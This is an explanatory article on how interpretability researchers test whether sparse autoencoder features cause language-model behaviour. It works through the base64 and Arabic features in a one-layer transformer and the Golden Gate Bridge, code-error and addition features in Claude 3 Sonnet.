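# Evidence that features inside language models cause behaviour

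## What it means for a feature to cause behaviour

In research on language models, a feature is a direction in a model's internal state that researchers take to represent a concept. An early example, from 2023, is active on base64, a code that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols ("Hello world" becomes "SGVsbG8gd29ybGQ="). When this feature is active, the model's output tends to continue in base64. The feature may help produce that output or only accompany it. To find out, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, have to change the feature while the model runs.

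### From tokens to logits

A language model predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are words, pieces of words or single characters. Most language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described transformers in terms that much of the later work has kept. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length ranges from a few hundred in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position.

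A stack of layers then updates the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. They multiply the vector by a matrix, apply a simple non-linear function (in the simplest version, negative numbers become zero) and multiply the result by a second matrix. The function's outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons. Both kinds of layer take their input from the stream and add their output back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

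After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

Experiments on the stream are easy to set up because layers contribute to it by addition. A vector that a researcher adds by hand has the same form as an earlier layer's contribution, and later layers process it in the same way.

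### How a sparse autoencoder defines a feature

The obvious place to look for concepts is the single neuron, and it works badly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. To recover such directions, researchers train a second, much simpler network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the internal state as a sum of a few active features:

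$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here x is the model's state at one token. Bricken and colleagues used the neuron activations of an MLP layer for x, and many later studies use the residual stream. The vector d_i is the direction of feature i and has length 1, and f_i(x) is the feature's activation, which measures how strongly it is present at this token. The vectors b and b_e are constants that the SAE learns. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature's activation is either zero or positive.

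The two formulas correspond to the two halves of the SAE. The encoder uses its matrix W_e to take a weighted sum of the numbers in x, which determines whether feature i is active and how strongly. The decoder reconstructs the state from the directions d_i. A feature's encoder weights and its decoder direction are separate sets of numbers, and the equations don't require them to match. People label a feature mostly by looking at texts on which the encoder gives it a high activation, but they intervene by moving the state along the feature's decoder direction.

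Training the SAE minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the total size of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's state, leaving the rest unexplained. The model runs without an SAE; researchers attach one afterwards to study the model.

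### Why correlation does not settle the matter

A long base64 string in a prompt activates the base64 feature. The same string may also lead the model to continue in base64 by another route, such as attention layers that copy patterns from earlier in the text. The prompt would then cause both the feature's activity and the output, so the two would be correlated across millions of documents even if no later layer used the feature.

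In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to distinguish three kinds of claim, taking the refusal of harmful requests as their example. On the lowest rung, a researcher observes that some internal activity predicts refusal. On the middle rung, the researcher changes that activity and finds that the rate of refusal changes. On the top rung, the researcher asks whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt with which it had complied. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) by itself gives a sparse description of the model's states, which Joshi and colleagues place on the lowest rung.

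An intervention addresses the problem of a common cause by altering only the feature and keeping the prompt the same, so the prompt cannot account for any difference in the model's output. But the result applies only to that edit on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues warn against inferring "this is the refusal mechanism" from "intervening here changes refusal".

SAEs raise a further doubt. They are trained only on the model's internal states, so a feature "could in theory represent structure in the training data alone", as Bricken and colleagues concede. For example, base64 text looks unlike other text, and that difference will affect the internal state whether or not the model uses it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, calls the selectivity of SAE features "correlational by construction", since the network may represent a feature that responds to a concept without using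 that feature.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, they had a language model describe what the feature responds to, then tested how well the description identified the tokens that activated it. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its features cannot be steps in a learned computation. They probably reflect regularities of the text that survive the random layers.

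However, features from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in the later layers. The scores also distinguished trained networks from random ones better in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear separation in a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues' findings are therefore a good reason not to treat a clean description of a feature as proof that it has a function, but no reason to dismiss the features of trained models as artefacts.

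SAE training does not use the model's output. Bricken and colleagues point out that this also has an advantage, because if changing a feature then alters the output in the way its label suggests, that agreement was not built into the training.

Earlier researchers had faced the same objection with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a model's internal states. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed such properties from the states of BERT, an early transformer. A probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property affected BERT's word predictions. Probes could identify phrase boundaries well, for example, but BERT predicted words just as accurately after that information was removed.

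### Four interventions

Most experiments on SAE features come down to one edit. The feature has activation f_i on some token, the researcher wants it to have the value f*, and so replaces the state x with

$$x' = x + (f^* - f_i)\, d_i$$

The edit replaces the feature's current contribution to x with the desired one and leaves the rest of x unchanged, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues get the same result in more steps. They split x into reconstruction and error, change one activation in the reconstruction, and add the error back unchanged. The later layers then run on the edited vector, x'.

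Three of the four standard interventions are choices of f*. The fourth, adding a direction, does not use f*. The third column of the table shows an example in which the feature starts at an activation of 3.

| Intervention | What the researcher sets | Change to the state if f_i = 3 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a direction | A multiple α of d_i, whatever f_i is; here α = 4 | +4 d_i | Does a push in this direction change the output? |
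| Clamping | f* = a fixed value; here 10 | +7 d_i | What is the output when the feature stays at this level? |
| Ablation | f* = 0 | −3 d_i | Does the output on this prompt depend on the feature being active? |
| Interchange | f* = the feature's value on a matched prompt; here 1 | −2 d_i | Does the feature carry the difference between the two prompts? |

People call both addition and clamping steering when the aim is to change the output, and the two are easy to mix up. Addition moves the state by the same amount at every token, while clamping moves it by an amount that depends on the feature's existing value. If the clamp is set to 5, a token where the feature was at 1 gets a push of +4 and a token where it was at 8 gets −3, so the same setting amplifies the feature in one place and suppresses it in another. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026)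 uses addition for this reason.

The strength of an edit also matters. Templeton and colleagues report that they typically had to clamp a feature outside the range they had observed on ordinary text to get interesting results. They also used negative values, which the encoder never produces. At 100 times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) call the values that a feature takes on ordinary inputs its natural range. Much of the dispute over steering concerns edits outside this range.

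Ablation usually keeps activations closer to their normal range, since a sparse feature is zero most of the time, but it can still produce an unusual state on a token where related features are active. Its effects can also be partial. Munigety trained an SAE on GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters, and gave the model sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some features responded strongly to one particular name. Ablation lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 logits, out of an average of 3.7. Yet with fifteen such features ablated at once, the model still got 98% of the sentences right, so the features contributed to its preference but it could usually choose the right name without them. Munigety also found that the more selective features tended to have weaker effects. This is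 a problem for ranking features by how selectively they respond, though the evidence comes from one small model on one narrow task.

Interchange is a narrower test than ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both are in English and state where a landmark is, so only the landmark differs. A researcher runs the Louvre prompt, saves some internal values, writes them into a run of the Colosseum prompt, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". Ablation at the same spot could also disrupt how the model processes English or statements of fact there. Heimersheim and Nanda mostly consider whole components, such as the output of an MLP layer, but the procedure is the same for a single SAE feature.

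Interchange can also be done in two directions. In what Che and Li call installation, the researcher copies the value from a prompt that shows the behaviour into one that does not, and in removal, the researcher copies it the other way.

### Four claims

"The feature causes the behaviour" can mean several things, and Che and Li sort the evidence into association, control, sufficiency and use. A house with central heating shows how these differ. Its boiler runs on cold mornings, and it has a temperature sensor in the hall.

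*Association* means that the sensor reads low on the mornings when the boiler runs. A kitchen thermometer that isn't wired to anything also reads low on those mornings, because the weather affects both the thermometer and the heating. For a feature, association means that it tracks the concept.

*Control* means that interfering with the sensor changes what the boiler does. If someone packs the sensor in ice and the boiler starts, the two must be connected somehow. But the wire might lead only to a frost guard, a safety device that fires the boiler when the pipes are about to freeze and never trips on an ordinary morning. Similarly, steering a feature far beyond its natural range might change the model's behaviour through a mechanism that plays no part in its normal operation.

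To test *sufficiency*, we can make the sensor give its usual cold-morning reading on a mild day, without using ice, and see whether the boiler runs as it does on a cold morning. If it does, an ordinary reading is enough to reproduce the behaviour. To test *use*, we can make the sensor give its mild-day reading on a cold morning. If the boiler stops, the heating depended on the sensor.

A feature can pass the test of sufficiency and fail the test of use, or the reverse. Suppose the house has a second sensor upstairs, and either sensor can start the boiler. The hall sensor is then sufficient, but resetting it on a cold morning changes nothing because the upstairs sensor still reads cold. If the boiler starts only when both read cold, the hall sensor fails the test of sufficiency but passes the test of use. Heimersheim and Nanda work through both arrangements as OR and AND gates inside a network,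 and conclude that neither result implies the other. When a backup may exist, finding that a feature's removal has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the feature isn't used. Che and Li express sufficiency and use as fractions of the natural difference in behaviour, so a feature can score low on one and high on the other.

Researchers disagree about how much steering alone can show. Templeton and colleagues labelled their features using only the texts that activated them. They then clamped the features on prompts where they had been inactive, and the outputs fitted the labels. They call this "compelling evidence" that their labels match the way the features "are used by the model". Che and Li answer that a large edit can work through pathways that the model does not ordinarily engage, so studies of this kind test whether features can control the model's behaviour. Che and Li have the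 stronger argument about whether the model uses the features. The steering results are good evidence that pushing along a feature's decoder direction has effects that fit its label, but testing whether the model relies on that direction without intervention requires an experiment at the feature's ordinary values.

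## The base64 feature in a one-layer model

The base64 feature comes from a very small transformer that Bricken and colleagues described in October 2023. The transformer has one attention layer, one MLP layer with 512 neurons, and a 128-dimensional residual stream. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and then trained SAEs of several sizes on the activations of the 512 neurons. The SAE they studied most closely, A/1, has 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. The letter stands for the transformer and the number for the SAE, so the base64 feature, A/1/2357, is feature 2357 of that SAE. A second transformer, B, has the same design and training data but started from different random weights.

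The one-layer model writes poor text, but it is useful for research because only a short calculation lies between its MLP layer and the logits. Researchers can therefore work out from the weights how a feature affects the output. In a deep model, every later layer can change that effect.

### What activates the feature

Base64 splits three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits and writes each group as one of 64 characters: A–Z, a–z, 0–9, + and /. The result looks random, and a language model can rarely predict the exact next characters. But once it recognises a base64 string, it can do better than chance by giving more probability to short, meaningless tokens such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp".

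To check that the feature tracks base64, Bricken and colleagues needed an independent measure of how much a string s looks like base64. They used the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{base64})}{P(s)}$$

The numerator treats s as a random base64 string, so each character has probability 1/64 if it belongs to the base64 alphabet and almost zero otherwise. The denominator is the product of the overall frequencies of the tokens in s. If "zF" makes up one token in a million, random base64 would produce it with probability 1/4,096, which is 244 times as high, so its score is about 5.5. If "the" makes up one token in 50, its score is about −8.6, because ordinary text produces it far more often than random base64 does.

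The correlation between this score and the feature's activation is only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attribute this mostly to the score, which they consider too broad. For instance, hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A–F, score highly because they look so unlike ordinary text, but another feature, A/1/3817, predicts them. The explanation is plausible, but it means that the evidence for the feature's selectivity comes from the texts that activate it at different strengths, not from the correlation.

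No single neuron is equivalent to the base64 feature, A/1/2357. The most closely correlated neuron has a correlation of 0.18 with it and also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. In transformer B, however, an SAE found a feature whose activations have a correlation of 0.85 with those of A/1/2357, and which also makes base64 tokens more likely in the output.

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford et al., 2017) reported the sentiment neuron, an early case of a single unit in a language model that represents a recognisable property of text. Bricken and colleagues had already found a base64 neuron in one-layer models with SoLU, an activation function designed to make single neurons easier to interpret. The feature appeared so reliably in their SAEs that they used its presence to check for bugs. It is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one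 training run. But transformers A and B were trained on the same text, so the match between them doesn't show whether either model uses the feature.

### One feature becomes three

A/1/2357 is inactive on single digits inside base64 strings, and the reason illustrates what Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their smallest SAE, A/0, has 512 features, and just one of them, A/0/45, responds to base64. It is active on every token of a base64 string. In A/1, with 4,096 features, three features divide up the same strings:

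- A/1/2357 is active mostly on letters.
- A/1/2364 is active mostly on digits.
- A/1/1544 is active on base64 that encodes ordinary text (ASCII, the standard code for English letters, digits and punctuation).

With 16,384 features, there are many more.

The digit feature exists because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model reads it, keeps neighbouring digits together. As one of the paper's authors explained on Twitter (thebasepoint, 2023), a "7" that stands alone as a token can't be followed by an "8", because the tokenizer would have produced "78" instead. So even in a random string, a lone digit carries information about what follows. The letter and digit features have very similar logit weights, except that the digit feature makes the ten digits less likely.

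The third feature was harder to identify. Brian Chen, a co-author, noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAg", the base64 encoding of three spaces. A space is the byte 00100000, so three of them give the bits 001000 000010 000000 100000, or the numbers 8, 2, 0 and 32, which base64 writes as I, C, A and g. Chen then ran the texts that activated the feature through a base64 decoder. According to thebasepoint, they all decoded into readable text, usually code.

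The split also matters for causal tests. The three features have similar decoder directions, but Bricken and colleagues found that their encoder weights point further apart. The features therefore respond to different tokens but push the output in nearly the same direction. If A/1/2357 were ablated, the model could still use the digit feature to predict base64 after a digit, and A/1/1544 could still be active where the string encodes text. A weak effect from ablating one of the three would not show that the model doesn't use base64 features.

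### From activations to logits

The effect of a feature on the output is easiest to follow through the calculation that comes after the MLP layer. The model multiplies the neuron activations by the layer's second matrix, W_down, and adds the result to the residual stream. It then normalises the stream (subtracts the mean and rescales the vector to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which produces the logits. For a feature with direction d_i, Bricken and colleagues multiply these steps together:

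$$v_i = d_i \, W_{\text{down}} \, N \, W_U, \qquad \Delta \text{logit}_k \approx f_i(x)\, v_{ik}$$

Here N is a fixed matrix that approximates the normalisation. The list v_i contains the feature's logit weight for each token k in the vocabulary. Multiplying this weight by the feature's activation gives the amount the feature adds to the token's logit.

Suppose the base64 feature has an activation of 5 and a logit weight of 0.4 for the token "zF" (both numbers are invented). The feature then adds 5 × 0.4 = 2 to the logit of "zF". If the other logits stay the same, this multiplies the token's odds by e², or about 7.4, which would raise a probability of 1% to about 6.9%.

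The feature raises many base64 tokens together, which limits how much probability each one gains. If 500 such tokens started at 0.01% each, or 5% in total, and each gained 2 logits, their total would rise to 28%, or 0.056% each. The model would be far more likely to write some base64 token, but any particular one would still be unlikely.

The logit weights of A/1/2357 are consistent with this. Most tokens in the vocabulary have weights near zero, while a separate, smaller group of tokens highly specific to base64 has high weights. The boundary between the groups is blurred because many base64 tokens have other uses, such as "fr", which is also an abbreviation for French. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a model should raise the probability of such a token by less, since it may already be fairly high for another reason.

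Logit weights describe what the feature would do if it were active, and could overstate its importance. The activations might be too small for their products with the weights to matter, or the feature might be active only where other features make the same tokens very unlikely. The fixed approximation N might also be poor. Researchers have to run the model with the feature changed to rule out these possibilities.

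### Ablation and pinning

Bricken and colleagues report these runs most fully for an Arabic-script feature, A/1/3450. Arabic script is easier to identify than base64 because it has its own range of Unicode characters. It makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. A token that activates the feature is therefore about 600 times as likely to be in Arabic script as a random token. The share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

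The feature A/1/3450 is inactive on some Arabic text. It was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different Arabic feature was active on each. Arabic characters also often take up two tokens, and the feature is typically active only on the second. Its correlation with a score for Arabic script is 0.74.

The ablation experiment removed the feature at every token of a text and compared the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next with and without it. On a short Arabic text where the feature was active throughout, ablation lowered the probability of every token in Arabic script and raised the probability of a full stop. The feature also helped to predict Arabic script where its activation was about half as strong, though the effects were smaller. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

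In this model, ablating a feature subtracts almost exactly its activation times its logit weight from each logit. Ablation and logit weights therefore had to agree on which logits rise and which fall, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Ablation also tests whether the changes are large enough to matter on real text, where other features also affect the logits. For the Arabic feature, they are. Because the researchers left the text unchanged and removed only the feature's ordinary activity, this is evidence that the model's predictions depend on the feature.

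In the pinning test, a form of clamping, they gave the model the prefix "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which has an obvious continuation. They then held A/1/3450 at its highest observed value and sampled text from the model. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, describes the output as Arabic text.

The pinned value is at the top of the feature's natural range, and an Arabic feature would normally be inactive in a list of numbers. But at each step in this one-layer model, a change to the MLP layer can reach the next token's logits only through W_down, the normalisation and W_U, which is the same path that the feature's ordinary activity takes. There is therefore much less reason to worry than in a deep model that the edit might work through a mechanism that plays no part in ordinary Arabic text. The pinning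 test mainly shows that the feature's effect on the logits is strong enough to override the number sequence.

There is less evidence for the other features. Bricken and colleagues analysed four of them in detail, including one for DNA sequences written in the letters A, C, G and T and one for Hebrew script. The table gives each feature's correlation with the score for its concept and with its counterpart in transformer B, along with the kind of causal evidence for it.

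| Feature | Correlation with score | Correlation with match in B | Logit weights | Ablation | Pinning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, A/1/3450 | 0.74 | 0.91 | Arabic characters and parts of them | Described in detail | Described in detail |
| DNA, A/1/2937 | 0.80 | 0.92 | Tokens such as "AGT" and "GCC" | Described for one DNA prefix | General statement |
| Base64, A/1/2357 | 0.38 | 0.85 | Base64 tokens | General statement | General statement |
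| Hebrew, A/1/416 | 0.55 | 0.92 | Hebrew characters and parts of them | General statement | General statement |

The DNA feature is active on the characters 5'-, which biologists write before a sequence to mark which end it starts from. These characters aren't DNA letters, but ablating the feature there made the model worse at predicting the DNA that followed. So the feature is active where DNA is about to appear, even if none has yet.

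Bricken and colleagues' detailed account of the base64 feature covers its logit weights. Their claims about ablation and pinning appear in a passage about how much of the MLP layer the SAE explains. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserves 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. They argue that this figure measures something real because the model uses individual features, and they give the Arabic and base64 features as examples. They write that ablating these features "decreases probabilities in the appropriate way" and that activating them artificially "causes a corresponding behavior". They also provide an interactive display with ablation results for every feature.

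The general statement is credible for base64 because the feature's logit weights and almost linear path to the output imply that its activity raises the logits of base64 tokens and that ablating it lowers them. The size of the effect on a real base64 string depends on the activations and on the other two base64 features. Generalising from these four features to all 4,096 would be a mistake, since Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked the four for being easy to analyse.

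### Input features and action features

Bricken and colleagues point out that every feature in this model has two descriptions. A/1/2357 is an "input feature" that responds to base64 strings and an "action feature" that makes them more likely. Both descriptions involve base64 because base64 text tends to follow base64 text. This can produce a loop when the model generates text. The feature makes tokens such as "Qg" and "zA" more likely, and if the model picks one of them, that token activates the feature again.

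For many features, the tokens that activate the feature differ from the tokens it makes more likely. A/0/341 is most active on the word "the" in mathematical text, and it makes words that might follow, such as "denominator" and "latter", more likely. This effect on the output explains why the feature is also active on "special" and "this", since a noun phrase can follow those words too. Names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE involve a pair of features, one active on words in capitals and the other on underscores. Each predicts the kind of token that activates the other.

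The description of the feature's inputs depends on its encoder weights, and the description of its actions depends on its decoder direction. In a comment that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, Neel Nanda reported that the median cosine similarity between the two was only 0.5 in his own SAE for a different one-layer model (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). He argued that the encoder has to distinguish a feature from similar ones, while the decoder only has to represent it accurately.

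In a one-layer model, the description of a feature's action is nearly exact because no attention layer or second MLP layer comes between the feature and the logits. The only non-linear step is the normalisation, which rescales every feature's contribution equally. We can therefore read a feature's action from its logit weights. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this simplicity may make their results less likely to carry over to models with more layers. In deeper models, what a feature does to the output can differ from what activates it. For example, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that responds strongly to tokens like "_primary" but, under strong steering, only makes the model repeat "school".

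### Features of the model or of the data

The data alone might still explain why the features look so orderly. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a network with random weights, as Heap and colleagues later did with the Pythia models. They made this network by shuffling the entries within each of the trained transformer's weight matrices, which kept the individual numbers but destroyed what the model had learned. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". The rest were mostly active on arbitrary-looking mixtures of contexts such as LaTeX and code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them.

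Automated scoring gave a more mixed result. Claude described each feature and then predicted its activity from the description. The median feature scored higher in the shuffled network than in the trained one, because a feature that always responds to the same token is very easy to describe. Among features that responded to more than one token, the trained network scored higher.

A test on the output side separated the networks more clearly. Claude received a feature's description and 100 tokens, half with high logit weights for that feature and half chosen at random, and judged which tokens could plausibly follow. Its median accuracy was 74% for features of the trained model, 53% for the model's neurons, and 50%, the level of chance, for the shuffled network.

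This comparison has two limits. First, the matrices between the MLP layer and the logits are random in the shuffled network, so Bricken and colleagues were not surprised that its result was at the level of guessing. Second, Claude had been shown each feature's ten highest-weighted tokens when it wrote the description. The test used different tokens, but the 74% still partly reflects how well a few of a feature's output tokens predict the others. The base64 and Arabic features provide a cleaner test. Their concepts are defined without reference to the logit weights, and the SAE was not trained on the model's output, yet the logit weights still favour the right tokens.

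### When similar features seem to act differently

Comparing transformers A and B exposed a problem with using logit weights to measure what a feature does. Features A/1/3949 and B/1/3321 are active on nearly the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.98. Both respond mainly to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations such as "@pone.0082392". Yet their logit weights are negatively correlated, which, taken at face value, would mean that the features have roughly opposite effects.

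Both features predict the full stop after "pone", the only token with a high logit weight in both models. The correlation counts every token in the vocabulary equally, so thousands of small values outweigh the one large value. Bricken and colleagues attribute these small values to interference. Under superposition, feature directions overlap, so each feature slightly shifts the logits of unrelated tokens. If those tokens are already very unlikely after "pone", the shifts barely change the model's predictions, and removing them would barely lower the training loss. The Arabic features show a milder version of the same problem. Their activations correlate at 0.91 across the two models, but their logit weights correlate at only 0.23, even though both features raise the logits of Arabic characters.

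A better comparison gives more weight to the tokens that occur in the text. Bricken and colleagues multiplied a feature's activation at each position by its logit weight for the token that came next. For the *PLOS ONE* features, that token is nearly always the full stop, so the irrelevant weights largely drop out. By this measure, features that were active on the same tokens in both models generally helped to predict the same next tokens too.

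## The Golden Gate Bridge, code-error and addition features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers can work out most of what a feature does to a one-layer model's output from the feature's logit weights, but they can't do this for a commercial model with many layers. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported on features in one such model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. They trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Any change they made there passed through the remaining layers before it reached the logits, so they had to run the model to see its effect.

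They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. The name 34M/31164353 means feature 31164353 of the largest one.

### How the clamping worked

At each token, the researchers clamped one feature in the SAE's reconstruction to a chosen value and left the error, the part of the state that the SAE failed to reconstruct, unchanged. The error could contain up to 35% of the variance in the state, so passing only the reconstruction to the later layers would have changed the output even without clamping. With the error added back, the model gives its normal output when no feature is clamped, so any difference must come from the clamp. But the error may also contain information about the concept, which clamping a feature does not remove.

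Templeton and colleagues give the strength of a clamp as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training text. For example, if that maximum were 8, clamping the feature to 10× would set its activation to 80. They applied the clamp at every token in both the user's question and the model's answer. The strength needed varied by feature, and they typically tried multiples between −10 and 10.

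### The bridge feature

The strongest activations of feature 34M/31164353 are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. In every language, this feature had a higher average activation than any other feature. It is also active on photographs of the bridge, although they trained the sparse autoencoder (SAE) only on text.

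With the Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped to 10× its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a related feature for transit infrastructure, 1M/3, to 5× its maximum had a milder effect. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model normally recommended walking, but with 1M/3 clamped it recommended walking across a bridge.

Anthropic then let the public try a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model's responses "begin to focus on the Golden Gate Bridge". The programmer Simon Willison recounts in his own *Golden Gate Claude* that he asked it for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which it justified by the bird's "striking orange color". Anthropic shut the demonstration down after 24 hours, according to *The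 Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025), which describes an attempt to reproduce it with an open model.

The demonstration showed that the effect did not depend on prompts that Anthropic had chosen. But the bridge feature is the least informative of the three main cases, because a direction that simply made words about the bridge more likely could produce much of the same behaviour. Its effect resembles that of pinning the Arabic feature in the one-layer model, which made the model write Arabic after a list of numbers.

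### The code-error feature

Templeton and colleagues found feature 1M/1013764 by giving the model a short Python function, `add(left, right)`, that mistakenly returned `left + rihgt`. The feature was active almost continuously from the misspelled variable onwards. It responded to the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not in the English instruction to "turn rihgt", so it isn't a general detector of typos. It was also active on bugs with no misspelling, such as division by zero and invalid inputs to functions. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

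These tests only establish what activates the feature. To test its effect on the model's output, the researchers gave the model a correct version of the function followed by the call `add(1, 2)`, and clamped the feature to 3× its maximum. The model invented an error message in the usual Python format, with a file name and line numbers. The last line falsely stated that Python cannot add an integer to an integer.

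Templeton and colleagues then reversed the edit, clamping the feature to −5× on the version with `rihgt`. The model normally predicts the error that Python would produce, that the name `rihgt` is not defined. With the feature clamped, it output 3, the answer the function would have returned without the mistake. When they also added `>>>`, which marks the start of a new line of code, to the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the function with the variable spelled correctly. They call this last result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt.

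Pushing the feature in both directions helps show that the edits didn't merely damage the model. A damaged model might well print an error message, since error messages are common in text like this. It is much less likely to print 3, because that requires ignoring the mistake and adding the two numbers.

The negative clamp was also applied where the feature was active, but it changes the activation much more than an ablation would. Ablation sets the feature to zero, which removes at most the feature's maximum activation. A clamp at −5× the maximum removes between five and six times that amount. The printed 3 therefore shows that a strong push against the feature can suppress the error message. To show that the model relies on the feature when it predicts an error, the message would have to disappear, or become less likely, with the feature set to zero.

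### The addition feature

Feature 1M/697189 is active on the names of functions that add numbers. If the code defines `bar` as a function that returns `x + y`, the feature is active when `bar` appears, but not if `bar` returns `x * y`. When `bar` only calls another function, `foo`, the feature is active if `foo` adds and inactive if `foo` multiplies. Whether the feature is active on a name therefore depends on code elsewhere in the prompt.

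Templeton and colleagues then asked the model for the output of a program in which `foo(x, y)` returns `x * y` and the program prints `foo(1, 2)`. The model normally answers 2 and says that `foo` returns the product of its inputs. With the addition feature clamped to 5×, it answered 3 and said that `foo` returns the sum of its inputs.

The numbers 1 and 2 are helpful because their product and sum differ, so the answer identifies the operation. Testing several pairs of numbers would be better still. If the clamped model answered 9 for 4 × 5 and 13 for 6 × 7, the feature could not be working by making the token "3" more likely. That explanation is already unlikely, because the feature responds to functions that add, whatever numbers they receive.

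Templeton and colleagues also have evidence about this feature from code that they did not edit. They calculated each feature's attribution, an estimate of how much the output depends on it. For a choice between two possible next tokens, a and b, the attribution of feature i is

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x \left(\text{logit}_a - \text{logit}_b\right)$$

The gradient, ∇_x, measures how quickly the gap between the two logits changes as the state x moves in each direction. Its product with d_i gives the change for one unit of the feature. The feature's attribution is that change multiplied by its activation, which estimates how much the gap would shrink if the feature were switched off. For example, if the feature has an activation of 2, and each unit raises the logit of "3" by 0.3 relative to that of "2", its attribution is 0.6.

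Logit weights serve the same purpose in the one-layer model, and they barely change between prompts. In a deep model, a unit's effect depends on what the later layers do with the rest of the prompt, so researchers have to recalculate the gradient for each prompt.

When the model had to execute code with an addition function, the addition feature was among the ten features with the strongest attributions. Unlike clamping at 5×, this result concerns the feature's ordinary activity, so it helps show whether the model normally uses the feature. However, attribution is only a linear estimate of the effect of ablating a feature. Templeton and colleagues also ablated every active feature on two other prompts, and the attributions correlated with the actual effects at about 0.8. The features' activations correlated with those effects at only 0.12, so how strongly a feature responds is a poor guide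 to how much it matters. A top-ten ranking also doesn't show how much of the model's answer depends on the addition feature, which could be a small share if many features contribute.

### What these results add to the one-layer evidence

The bridge, code-error and addition features were labelled only by what activates them, yet the labels also matched the model's outputs when the features were turned on in prompts where they had been inactive. As in the one-layer model, the SAE's training did not require this match. But in the one-layer model, a feature could only make a nearly fixed list of tokens more or less likely.

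Clamping the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet led to an error message about the particular function call in the prompt, and clamping the addition feature led to the correct sum of the two numbers. To produce these outputs, the model's later layers had to combine the edited direction with other information in the state. It would be a strange coincidence if the outputs matched the features' labels but the later layers had never learned to respond to those directions.

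In its announcement of the paper, Anthropic said that the steering results validate that features "aren't just correlated with the presence of concepts in input text". The results do show this, since the prompt stayed the same and the output changed. Anthropic also said that the features are likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world and uses these representations in its behaviour. The coincidence argument gives this some support but does not show how much the model depends on a feature in normal operation. The attribution result is better evidence for that, but it covers only the addition feature among these three.

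### Large edits, selected examples and weak activations

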